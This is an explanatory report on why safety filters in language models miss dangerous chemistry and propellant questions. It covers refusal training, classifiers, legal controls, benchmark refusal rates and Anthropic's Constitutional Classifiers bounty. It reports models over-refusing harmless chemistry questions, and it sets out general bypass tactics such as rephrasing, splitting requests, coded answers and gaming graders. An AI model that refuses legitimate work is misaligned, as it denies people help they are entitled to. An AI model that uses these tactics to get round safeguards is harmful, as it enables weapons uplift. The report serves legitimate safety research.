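# How Safety Filters in Language Models Fail to Block Dangerous Technical Information

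## How safety filters work and what counts as a bypass

A large language model is a program that writes text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, and then build it into products such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because that writing includes a good deal of chemistry, engineering and military history, a capable model can explain some things that would help a person make explosives, poisons or other weapons. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training, filters, monitoring and account bans. A bypass, more commonly called a jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to give an answer that its safeguards should have blocked.

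No developer has managed to rule out bypasses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every setting. The US Government Accountability Office, which does research and audits for Congress, had reached much the same view two months earlier in *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a short overview rather than an audit. It concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, partly because these systems cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. Safeguards have grown stronger since then. But in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI still thought it likely that some widely reusable bypasses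 exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind all current chatbots. Its stated aim was to make them slow and laborious to find.

### The path of one request

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot how to store a pesticide over the winter. The question is harmless, but it concerns a toxic chemical, and several safeguards apply to it.

One of these filters is built into the model itself. In refusal training, developers show the model many requests along with better and worse responses, and adjust it towards the better ones. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and developers use the ratings to adjust it. For biology, OpenAI drew its examples from real conversations, artificial ones and mixtures of the two. The training produces a tendency to decline in the same network that would otherwise write the answer.

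That network processes the whole conversation, including earlier messages and uploaded files, so it has plenty of context for the gardener's question. But it has no independent evidence about the person typing, so it can't verify a claim to be a gardener or a chemist. OpenAI partly makes up for this by training Astra with a second, stricter boundary for refusals, which the company can switch on in high-risk situations.

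Next, a classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller AI system, checks the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on cheaper filters, describes separate classifiers for requests and answers as standard for the most advanced models, because training alone does not yet prevent all misuse. A request classifier acts early, but it has to judge a question before any answer exists, and a question about storing a pesticide uses most of the same words as a question about misusing one. It also lacks context if it reads only the latest message. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, recommends that filters take in the conversation history, since a harmful purpose may emerge only over several messages.

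OpenAI's version begins with a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, whether or not they are harmful. A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then compares the chatbot's response with a written list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. The classifier might well pick out the gardener's question, but a response about shelves and locked cupboards should pass the second check.

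Checking the answer is much more informative than checking the request, because any dangerous detail is already in the text. But chatbots display their text as they produce it, so a filter that waits for the end causes a delay, and one that steps in halfway may be too late to block the first half. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors numerical patterns inside the model as it writes. When the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the display and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or continues. The Google researchers like such internal monitors mainly because they need less computation than having another model read all the text.

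A check on a single answer cannot cover what the user later does with it or what else the user has collected. OpenAI notes, in discussing cyberattacks, that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful.

Later review of accounts is the safeguard against that problem. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for violent threats and similar dangers. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or ban the user, including from any other accounts that person has. Users can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

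This kind of review covers weeks of activity, compared with seconds for a filter, but it cannot retract an answer the model has already given. It also has trouble telling people apart. When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, as many do, OpenAI can single out one of that business's customers only if the business attaches an identifier to the customer's requests. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and accepts that it will sometimes catch people doing valuable defensive work.

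The company tolerates some leakage at the earlier stages because it assumes that a person trying to cause severe biological or chemical harm would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. One stray answer would then matter less than a steady supply. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made a similar assumption in a May 2025 report on its own safeguards, referring to dozens of queries over weeks or months. The assumption is plausible for a long laboratory project but less reassuring for any hazard simple enough to fit in one reply.

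### Why refusal training generalises imperfectly

Refusal training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model's responses to the training examples come out right, rather than giving the model an explicit rule to look up. The developer then hopes that the model will treat new requests like the examples they resemble. Nobody specifies what counts as a resemblance. The model learns this in training, and it may learn something shallow, such as alarming vocabulary, that happens to accompany harmful intent in the examples. A person can ask for the same thing in any language and at any length, bluntly or politely, all at once or in pieces, so a finite set of examples can't cover every way of asking.

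In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how much wording alone can affect whether a model answers a harmful request. He phrased each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, and both AI judges and people confirmed that the intent had not changed. Gemma-4-31B-IT, which anyone can download, answered 12 of the requests in one phrasing and 340 in another. To check whether the second phrasing had asked for something milder, Karne graded the answers against the original requests. For 86% of the requests that the model refused in the bluntest phrasing but answered in a softer one, two separate graders both found at least one harmful answer.

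Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct bypasses themselves and train the model to refuse them. This helps, but developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse. They cite a public contest that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how effective the method can be. With the production filters switched off, the company ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts that other AI systems had designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%, partly because the prompts had been designed to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacking system that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra had learned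 to refuse more than the specific attacks it was trained on. But a fixed set contains only attacks that have already been found. When OpenAI searched for new techniques against the model and its filters together, it found more bypasses that drew out help with cyberattacks, and had to patch them.

### Defence in depth

Each safeguard sometimes fails, so developers use several together, a strategy called defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a stack lets little through if the holes do not line up.

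A second safeguard helps most when it fails on different requests from the first. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If they fail on the same requests, 10% get past both, and the second safeguard adds no protection. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals for biology separately from its classifiers.

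Karne found that filters often miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse. He tested seven filters, some that read the text of a request and others that read the model's internal activity, each set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations. Every filter caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of the requests that it answered. For the phrasing that the model answered most often, the ratio of the first share to the second ranged from 1.1 to 6.4, depending on the filter. Of the 21 possible pairs of filters, 15 missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. When he held a pair to the same 1% rate of false alarms, blocking a request if either filter flagged it never worked better than the best single filter.

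These filters judged requests only. A classifier that checks the finished answer may not share the weakness, because the harmful content is there however the question was phrased. Retraining can also reduce the weakness. After Karne retrained one filter on differently phrased versions of the same requests, both harmful and harmless, its catch rate on requests the model would answer rose from 24% to 89%. His result is a good reason to doubt any calculation that multiplies the failure rates of separate layers as if they were independent.

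### What counts as a bypass

A public library might have a chatbot that may discuss any detective novel on the shelves but must never give away an ending. A way of asking that makes the chatbot name the murderer is a bypass. The bypass is narrow if it works for only one novel, and universal if the reader can reuse it across the whole shelf without inventing anything new. For weapons, Anthropic considers a bypass to be of the most worrying kind if it draws detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Companies give this breadth heavy weight when they rate the severity of a bypass.

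Some other replies look like bypasses but are not. If the doctor is the culprit and the chatbot names the vicar, the reader has a wrong answer and the ending has not been revealed. Testers who count every reply that is not a refusal as a bypass will therefore overstate the problem. OpenAI's outside testers had to look for bypasses that left the model able to do the forbidden task properly, because some tricks get the model to answer but also make its answers worse.

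An answer the rules allow is not a bypass either. For example, the library's rule lets the chatbot name a novel's author or describe the country house where the body is found. A reader who thinks these answers give too much away is objecting to the rule itself, and a better filter would not resolve that objection.

Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a reader might ask the library's chatbot to summarise a review from a website, not knowing that the reviewer has hidden in it an instruction to recommend a particular bookshop. The reader has asked for nothing forbidden and is the victim of the attack. Some definitions are broader. OpenAI also counts a user's direct attempts to override a developer's instructions, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues used the term for inputs designed to get around safeguards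 in general. Their much-repeated finding that attackers succeed about half the time when given ten tries comes from tests of prompt injection and does not measure how often people obtain weapons instructions.

Knowledge is dual use when it serves both good and bad ends. A full plot summary, for example, can help a teacher prepare a class or help a prankster ruin the book for a friend. Uplift is how much the model's help adds to what a person could already do. The library's chatbot provides almost no uplift if it reveals an ending that an online encyclopaedia already gives, but a lot if the novel is unpublished and the library holds the only manuscript. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how two groups perform the same task, one with the model and the other with, for instance, only an ordinary internet connection. A bypass that provides no uplift is still a failure of the safeguard, though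 it does little damage.

### Measuring the errors

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request, as when the library's chatbot refuses to say where a railway line ends, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through, such as a question about which character is missing from the sequel. Attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the model gave what the testers counted as a forbidden answer. If testers try 200 times to get an ending and succeed 30 times, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on which books they chose and what they accepted as a success. Because it also depends on how many tries they had, OpenAI reports some of its results against the number of attempts and credits the model only if it gives no forbidden answer in any of them.

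Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio has pointed out that responses short of a refusal vary widely in risk, so not all of the remaining 17.1% were dangerous answers.

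Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in tests like this one, so a larger share of the requests a filter blocks are harmless. For example, if a chatbot received 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful, a filter that caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
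|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The filter stops 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f its false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f).

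Because p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. Cutting the false positives to a tenth, with the catch rate unchanged, would raise the figure to 16%. On a test set in which half the requests are harmful, 99.5% of the original filter's blocks would be correct. A developer can therefore report excellent test results for a filter that, in daily use, blocks almost entirely harmless requests.

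In this example, a company that banned users after a single block would be acting on a harmless request 98 times out of 100, which is why account review looks for patterns and brings in human readers. The same arithmetic explains the two-stage filter. Suppose the roughly 5,095 flagged requests go to a slower, more careful check that confirms 95% of the harmful ones and only 5% of the harmless ones. The system now blocks about 90 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, and runs the slower check on about half a percent of its traffic. However, it misses 10 harmful requests instead of 5, because a request now gets through if either check misses it.

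## Why questions about propellants and dangerous chemicals are hard to filter

The error rates in the previous section depend on sorting requests into harmful and harmless ones, which is often the hardest part in chemistry. Propellants, which burn to drive a rocket or a bullet, are a good example. They lie somewhere between fuels and explosives, and engineers, hobbyists and students ask about them for ordinary reasons.

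### What makes the sorting hard

Much of the chemistry behind weapons also has peaceful uses. A material that gives off gas very quickly can launch a satellite, break rock in a quarry or inflate an airbag. Nitroglycerin, an explosive, has also been used as a heart medicine since the nineteenth century. Poisons and drugs raise the same problem. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, a summary of a proposed EU law, lists industries that depend on chemicals also used to make illegal drugs. These industries include pharmaceuticals, batteries, cosmetics, water treatment, food additives, fertilisers and dyes. A filter that blocked every question about such chemicals would also block questions about much of what chemistry students learn.

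The purpose of a question is rarely clear from its wording. A mining engineer, a crime novelist and a would-be bomber can all ask why one explosive is more stable than another. The purpose usually goes unstated, because the bomber has good reason to hide it and the engineer sees no need to mention it.

A person can also split a harmful project into ordinary questions. A rocketry club designing a motor needs to know about combustion, the strength of metals, heat insulation and local permit rules. Someone building a weapon needs many of the same answers. Their questions may look much alike, even to a filter that reads the whole conversation.

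Danger also rises gradually with detail. Answers can range from the statement that rockets burn fuel to a set of instructions that a beginner could follow without any other source. General types of propellant, the properties engineers want from them and the reasons some designs fail are in between. A filter has to either allow or block each answer, and wherever the developer puts the cut-off, the answers just below it will be almost as useful as those just above it.

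Deleting the most dangerous documents from the training data achieves less than one might expect, because those documents apply general chemistry to particular cases, and a capable model still retains the general chemistry. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested 13 models, without tools, on 800 questions about the properties of individual molecules, such as their weight or number of rings. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96%. A developer could not remove this competence without ruining the model for chemists.

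The same models had much poorer practical judgement. Wang and his co-authors work at onepot AI, which is building an automated chemistry laboratory, and they asked the models to predict which of the company's past reactions had worked. On seven of eight reaction types, a simple statistical model trained on the company's own data beat every language model. No model did significantly better than chance at choosing the better of two catalysts, substances that speed up a reaction. A model that works out an unfamiliar procedure from general principles may therefore get it wrong, but this is poor protection. A person with a workshop can try a reaction and learn from the result, which the models could not do, and a faulty procedure for an explosive can also hurt people.

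### What the law controls

Developers have no legal list of forbidden sentences to enforce. The main legal instruments control substances, equipment, sales or purposes, and where they do cover information, they mostly exempt whatever is already public.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons largely by purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone. A rocket propellant that serves only to drive a rocket is therefore not a chemical weapon.

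The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or easily could be, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or pose some other risk, but that industry may make in bulk. The schedules determine which chemicals are subject to verification, and according to the annex they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A filter that blocked every name on them would block questions about bulk industrial chemicals but miss any poison not on the lists.

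The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among a group of countries to restrict exports that could help others build missiles. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers complete rockets and drones, their components and, in Item 4, propellants, their chemical ingredients and the equipment for producing them. It also covers "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This can include formulae, manuals, training and, in principle, a chatbot's answer. But the controls do not apply to basic scientific research or to anything already available without restrictions on sharing it.

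United States export rules have similar exemptions. For military goods, *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), covers information required to design, produce, operate or repair them. It excludes scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and general descriptions of a system. This provides a rough scale of detail, from textbook principles to production instructions, but no guidance for material in between. Even production instructions are excluded once they are public.

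A separate set of American rules covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, these rules generally do not control information that anyone can get from a library, an open conference or a public website. An exception is a computer file that is ready to go into a machine tool or 3D printer and produce a firearm, which remains controlled even after somebody posts it online. The rule for these files depends on how directly a person can use the information, and a chemistry filter has to make a similar judgment.

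The European Union tries to stop homemade explosives at the point of sale. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) explains that members of the public may not buy or possess the most sensitive precursors unless their country issues licences and grants them one. A business that sells to a professional customer must ask for proof of identity, the customer's trade and the intended use, and assess whether the use fits the trade. It must keep this information for 18 months and report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. A seller therefore has evidence about the buyer that a text filter lacks.

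Even a list of substances can become outdated. The European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, a later consultation on updating the regulation, asked about the threat from "alternative explosives precursors", presumably chemicals that bomb-makers could turn to when the listed ones become hard to buy.

An American criminal statute comes closest to regulating instructions themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's legal analysis *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the statute makes it a crime to teach people to make or use explosives, or to distribute information about it, if the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. During the Senate debate, Orrin Hatch noted that many people in the explosives industry legitimately teach others how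 to make their products. The same instructions can therefore be legal in a company's training course but criminal when an accomplice provides them, and a filter that processes only the text can't distinguish the two cases.

### Where explosives fit in company rules

Developers have to decide for themselves what to block, and they have built their strictest safeguards around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, mainly because of concerns about biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

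As used here, CBRN does not include conventional explosives and propellants. The term is narrower than "weapon of mass destruction," which in American criminal law also covers ordinary bombs and grenades, according to the Congressional Research Service. Explosives are chemical products, however, so a chemistry filter may flag a question about one. OpenAI's two-stage filter would then block the answer only if it matched the company's list of threats.

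Usage policies often prohibit more than the filters block. In 2025, Anthropic added high-yield explosives by name to its usage policy, alongside CBRN weapons. But a policy is a rule for customers, and it prevents an answer only if refusal training or a classifier enforces it. For conventional explosives, enforcement probably relies more on refusal training.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Many safety tests count only unsafe answers. *SoSBench* (2025) used a language model to turn laws and regulations into 3,000 prompts describing realistic misuse in six scientific fields. DeepSeek-R1 broke the rules in 84.9% of its answers and GPT-4.1 in 50.3%. Both models are now old, and a model that refused every chemistry question would have had a perfect score.

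Wang and colleagues also measured needless refusals. They asked 11 models how to make each of 282 molecules. Fifty were harmless, and the rest were explosives, chemical-warfare agents, poisons, controlled drugs or substances banned in sport. A reply could be a clean refusal, a full answer or a "partial disclosure", in which the model gave some relevant chemistry before it refused or the provider's safety system cut it off. The refusal rates below exclude partial disclosures, and each is an average over four versions of the request. All the models except DeepSeek V4 Flash ran at their high reasoning setting.

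| Model | Refused: harmless molecules | Refused: chemical-warfare agents | Refused: explosives | Partly disclosed: explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 39% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 97% | 97% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6% | 89% | 80% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 83% | 80% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 66% | 40% | 9% |
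| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 47% | 38% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 refused 97% of explosives requests and only 7% of harmless ones, but about 18% of its replies on explosives were partial disclosures (last column). It therefore refused explosives requests without disclosing anything only about 80% of the time (0.97 × 0.82), compared with about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 disclosed nothing on explosives, but it refused 39% of requests about harmless molecules. It also declined 75 of the 800 basic questions about molecular properties, most of them about large biological molecules.

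The researchers combined the two errors into a single score,

A = √(c × q),

where c is the share of harmless requests that the model answers and q is its average refusal rate over the five groups of controlled substances. Because the formula multiplies the two, a model does badly if either is close to zero. Muse Spark refused nearly everything and scored about 23%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which answered nearly everything, scored close to zero. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% and Fable 5 about 84%.

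The score depends on what the researchers decided a model should refuse. All five groups have equal weight, so explaining how to make a medicine banned in sport lowers a model's score as much as explaining how to make a nerve agent. Every request was about making a substance, so the test doesn't measure how models handle questions about storing, detecting or disposing of the same substances, which professionals often ask. The test also used only single molecules, whereas many propellants are mixtures whose behaviour depends on the proportions.

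Results on a second set of 201 molecules suggest that some models rely on recognising familiar names and structures. Most of the molecules were designer drugs, close chemical relatives of controlled drugs. GPT-5.5's score fell from about 85% to 67%, while Fable 5's fell from 84% to 80%. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 may recognise known molecules better than it assesses risk. This is plausible, but the set also included substances not on any drug schedule, and some of GPT-5.5's extra answers about those may have been reasonable.

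Another paper, *SafeMol* (2026), describes a method for training chemistry models to refuse hazardous requests while still answering legitimate ones about the same dangerous molecules. It improved safety, but the models also began to refuse some requests for laboratory procedures involving harmless molecules. The researchers found no strong connection between these refusals and how closely the harmless molecules resembled hazardous ones from the training set, so steering the model away from chemical look-alikes would probably not solve the problem.

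Earlier models differed just as widely. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) tested four models, mainly on questions about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while Mistral attempted all of them. Refusals have not necessarily become more precise since then. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether a certain nerve agent has a detectable odour. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had answered, as did the models from every other developer in the study. This is a single question, but people who design protective equipment or assess exposure need the answer.

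### Three questions about one propellant

Suppose a person asks why solid rocket propellant contains its own oxidiser, how carriers classify it for transport, and what a working formulation is.

A textbook answers the first question. Burning needs a fuel and an oxidiser, a substance that supplies oxygen or does the same job. A car engine takes oxygen from the air. A rocket motor burns its fuel inside a nearly closed casing, far faster than air could flow in, and may have to work where there is no air. Manufacturers therefore mix the oxidiser into the solid fuel. Once lit, the block burns along its exposed surface, and hot gas rushes out through a nozzle and pushes the rocket the other way. Because the material needs no air, smothering it won't put it out, which is a good reason to teach the principle to anyone who works near it.

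The second question concerns paperwork and safety. International transport rules, which the United Nations publishes as a model for national law, put explosives in Class 1 and divide the class by what would happen in an accident. Division 1.1 covers goods that could explode all at once, Division 1.3 those that mainly pose a fire hazard with only a minor blast or flying fragments, and Division 1.4 those that present only a small hazard. Solid propellants can fall into any of the three, depending on their packaging and how they behave in standard tests. Carriers use the classification to choose labels and vehicles and to decide what may travel alongside, and none of this information explains how to make the material.

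A reply to the third question would name particular substances, give their proportions and explain how to prepare them. A student of aerospace engineering might ask out of curiosity, but the reply would be equally useful to a bomb-maker. Small changes in the mixture can also turn a steady burn into an explosion. The American legal definition of an explosive, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, likewise includes mixtures of oxidising and combustible parts "in such proportions, quantities, or packing" that igniting them may cause an explosion. A general chatbot should decline this request and could offer to explain the principles instead.

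All three questions share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a filter that looks for the topic can't separate them. The verb helps a little, since the first question is about explaining, the second about classifying and the third about making. But a person can easily change the verb, so the finished answer is better evidence. A filter could check whether the answer combines specific materials, their proportions and an ordered procedure, and whether a reader could act on it without finding anything else. No single sign is enough, since the transport answer contains numbers and a safety data sheet may list ingredients with percentages. Even the combination isn't enough, because a bread recipe has it too, so the filter also has to recognise that the material is hazardous.

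This check still misses a formulation that a user collects piece by piece, although an earlier question about avoiding a permit or hiding a purchase may reveal the purpose. It may also block an engineer who needs the details for work. A developer can reduce that risk by checking who the user is, much as the European seller checks a buyer, and giving approved professionals a different model. OpenAI does something like this with GPT-Rosalind, which has looser safeguards and restricted availability. GPT-Rosalind refused only 26% of the requests about explosives in tests by Wang and colleagues. Because this arrangement bases part of the decision on who the user is, its safety depends on how carefully the company approves people and protects their accounts.

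### Does it matter if the information is public?

A common objection to these filters is that the information is already public, so a refusal protects nobody and only annoys the student. The export rules give this objection some support, since they exempt most published information. The objection is strong for the first two propellant questions, because the answers are in ordinary reference works and help almost nobody do harm.

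The argument that public information is safe to repeat is much weaker for complete instructions. Public information can still lead to crimes, as the history of the American statute on bomb-making instructions shows. According to the Congressional Research Service, instructions for a bomb like the one used in Oklahoma City in 1995 were on the internet within hours of the attack. Congress asked the Justice Department to study the problem. The department found that bomb-making "cookbooks" were readily available, on the internet and elsewhere, and that people had used them to commit crimes and would continue to do so. It concluded that a new law could help without violating free speech. The exemptions in export law therefore do not show that published instructions are harmless, since governments have other reasons for leaving published material alone, including free speech and the difficulty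 of recalling it.

A model can also do more than repeat a document. Public information on a hazardous subject is scattered, and parts of it are wrong, outdated or written for specialists. Someone using a search engine has to find the sources, decide which to trust and notice what they leave out. A good model can combine them into one account, correct the errors, explain unfamiliar terms and answer questions when something goes wrong. Each of these can provide uplift even if every fact was already online. The American exception for firearm files follows a similar logic, because a file that a machine can use directly stays controlled even when anyone can download it.

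Experiments are needed to measure how much uplift a model provides, and the reply to the objection can overstate it. A model can correct a bad source only if its own information is more accurate, and the weak results on predicting reactions are a reason to doubt that it always is. It may also add its own mistakes and state them confidently. But a model shouldn't be compared with a correct document that exists somewhere, because a person with limited skill and time may never find or understand that document. A later section describes investigators who asked chatbots about explosives. Such tests can show that a model answers, but not how much uplift the answer provides.

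## Constitutional Classifiers: a filter built for weapons questions

A useful chemistry filter has to let through nearly everything that students and engineers ask and still stop the rare answer that would help someone build a weapon. In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for training one in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They concentrated on universal bypasses in CBRN subjects, which in effect give a novice a model with no safeguards. They reasoned that a novice can't check a model's chemistry, needs help with almost every step of a weapons project, and needs specific detail rather than general knowledge.

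### From written rules to a trained filter

The method starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list in ordinary English of the kinds of content the filter should block and the kinds it should allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the harmful side includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The harmless side includes common medicines, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the example that the filter should allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A filter trained without the harmless side refuses too many ordinary questions.

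The researchers then had a language model write a large number of training examples. They used a "helpful-only" model, a version without refusal training that will answer almost anything. It wrote questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known bypasses. An automated attacker added new attacks, some spread over several messages, and contractors supplied harmless questions.

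The developer can adapt this approach quickly to a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for someone to attempt the misuse. But the training data can be no better than the list and the language model's guesses about what people will ask.

The researchers used this data to train two classifiers, each starting from an existing Claude model. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt. They trained it to block harmful requests. They also trained it to block attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, because the output classifier reads only the answer and might not recognise a coded one.

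The output classifier runs while the chatbot writes its answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a fixed threshold, the system stops the answer.

In training, each example answer had a single label y, which was 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 if it was not. The classifier's estimate after token t is p(t), and training reduced this penalty:

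penalty = − Σ [ y × log p(t) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p(t)) ]

The sum runs over every token in the answer. The penalty is small when the estimates are close to the label, and it grows very quickly when the classifier is confident and wrong. The full formula has another term that preserves the model's general ability to predict text. During training, the researchers gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far in the answer. This matches how the filter works in practice, since a later low estimate can't restart an answer that the system has already stopped.

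### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Red teaming means authorised attempts to defeat safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic organised its red teaming through HackerOne, which runs "bug bounties", in which firms pay outsiders to report security flaws. From 800 applicants, it invited 405, including academics, experienced testers and some motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filter at least three times.

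The participants received ten forbidden CBRN questions and a description of how the system worked. They had to find one technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten with the filter on. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions its technique got answered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total.

To grade the reports, the researchers had a helpful-only model answer the same questions and turned its answers into checklists. An AI grader then scored each reported answer against them. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average, and a universal bypass had to pass on all ten questions. For most of the programme, participants could see which of their answers had passed and try once more.

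None of the 113 reports succeeded on ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six at the half-detail level. When the researchers required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, though the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. One report seemed at first to succeed completely, but it depended on a programming mistake that let the software display up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text.

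People usually summarize this result as more than 3,000 hours of testing without a universal bypass. The hours are an estimate from usage logs, adjusted using participants' own reports of their time. The central estimate is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), but Sharma and colleagues caution that self-reported hours may have inflated it.

The paper defines a "universal bypass" as a technique that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field, but the test required answers to all ten, so a report with nine would have failed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this choice at the time because a technique that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic has continued to distinguish universal bypasses from narrow ones. When the US government acted over a narrow bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026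 (covered in a later section), Willison (2026) observed that the company was still claiming that nobody had found a universal one.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success matters less than it might seem. They say the best reports mostly exploited the grader. Some participants asked a milder question than the forbidden one, and others drew out very long answers that earned points through volume. The researchers also model a weapons project as a series of steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If a project had ten steps and needed a detailed answer at every one, the chance of success would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

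That figure assumes the steps are independent, and they probably aren't, because a person who finds a trick that works on one step will try it on the next. It also depends heavily on the number of steps. For a hazard simple enough to fit in one reply, the attacker's chance is 60% by the same calculation.

A more basic problem was that the prototype was unusable as a product. The researchers had tuned it to be as hard to defeat as possible, and it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

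### A cheaper and less strict version

The paper's better-known figures come from a later version of the classifiers, which Anthropic built from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of harmless categories. This version covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it with a large set of machine-generated attacks, including kinds absent from the training data. The success rate of these attacks was 86% against refusal training alone and 4.4% with the classifiers added.

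In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is few enough that chance could explain the difference. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Broader classifiers, which the researchers trained by the same method to cover the whole CBRN list, would have blocked more ordinary traffic, about 1.74%.

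The filter that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks in the bounty refused 44% of traffic. Another version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, but it had faced only automated tests when the paper came out. Anthropic has since replaced the classifiers and the models they guarded, so these numbers don't describe its current systems.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of the system focused on chemical weapons. Participants had to pass eight levels in order, each by getting a detailed answer to one question. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, spending an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. On the third day the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal bypass.

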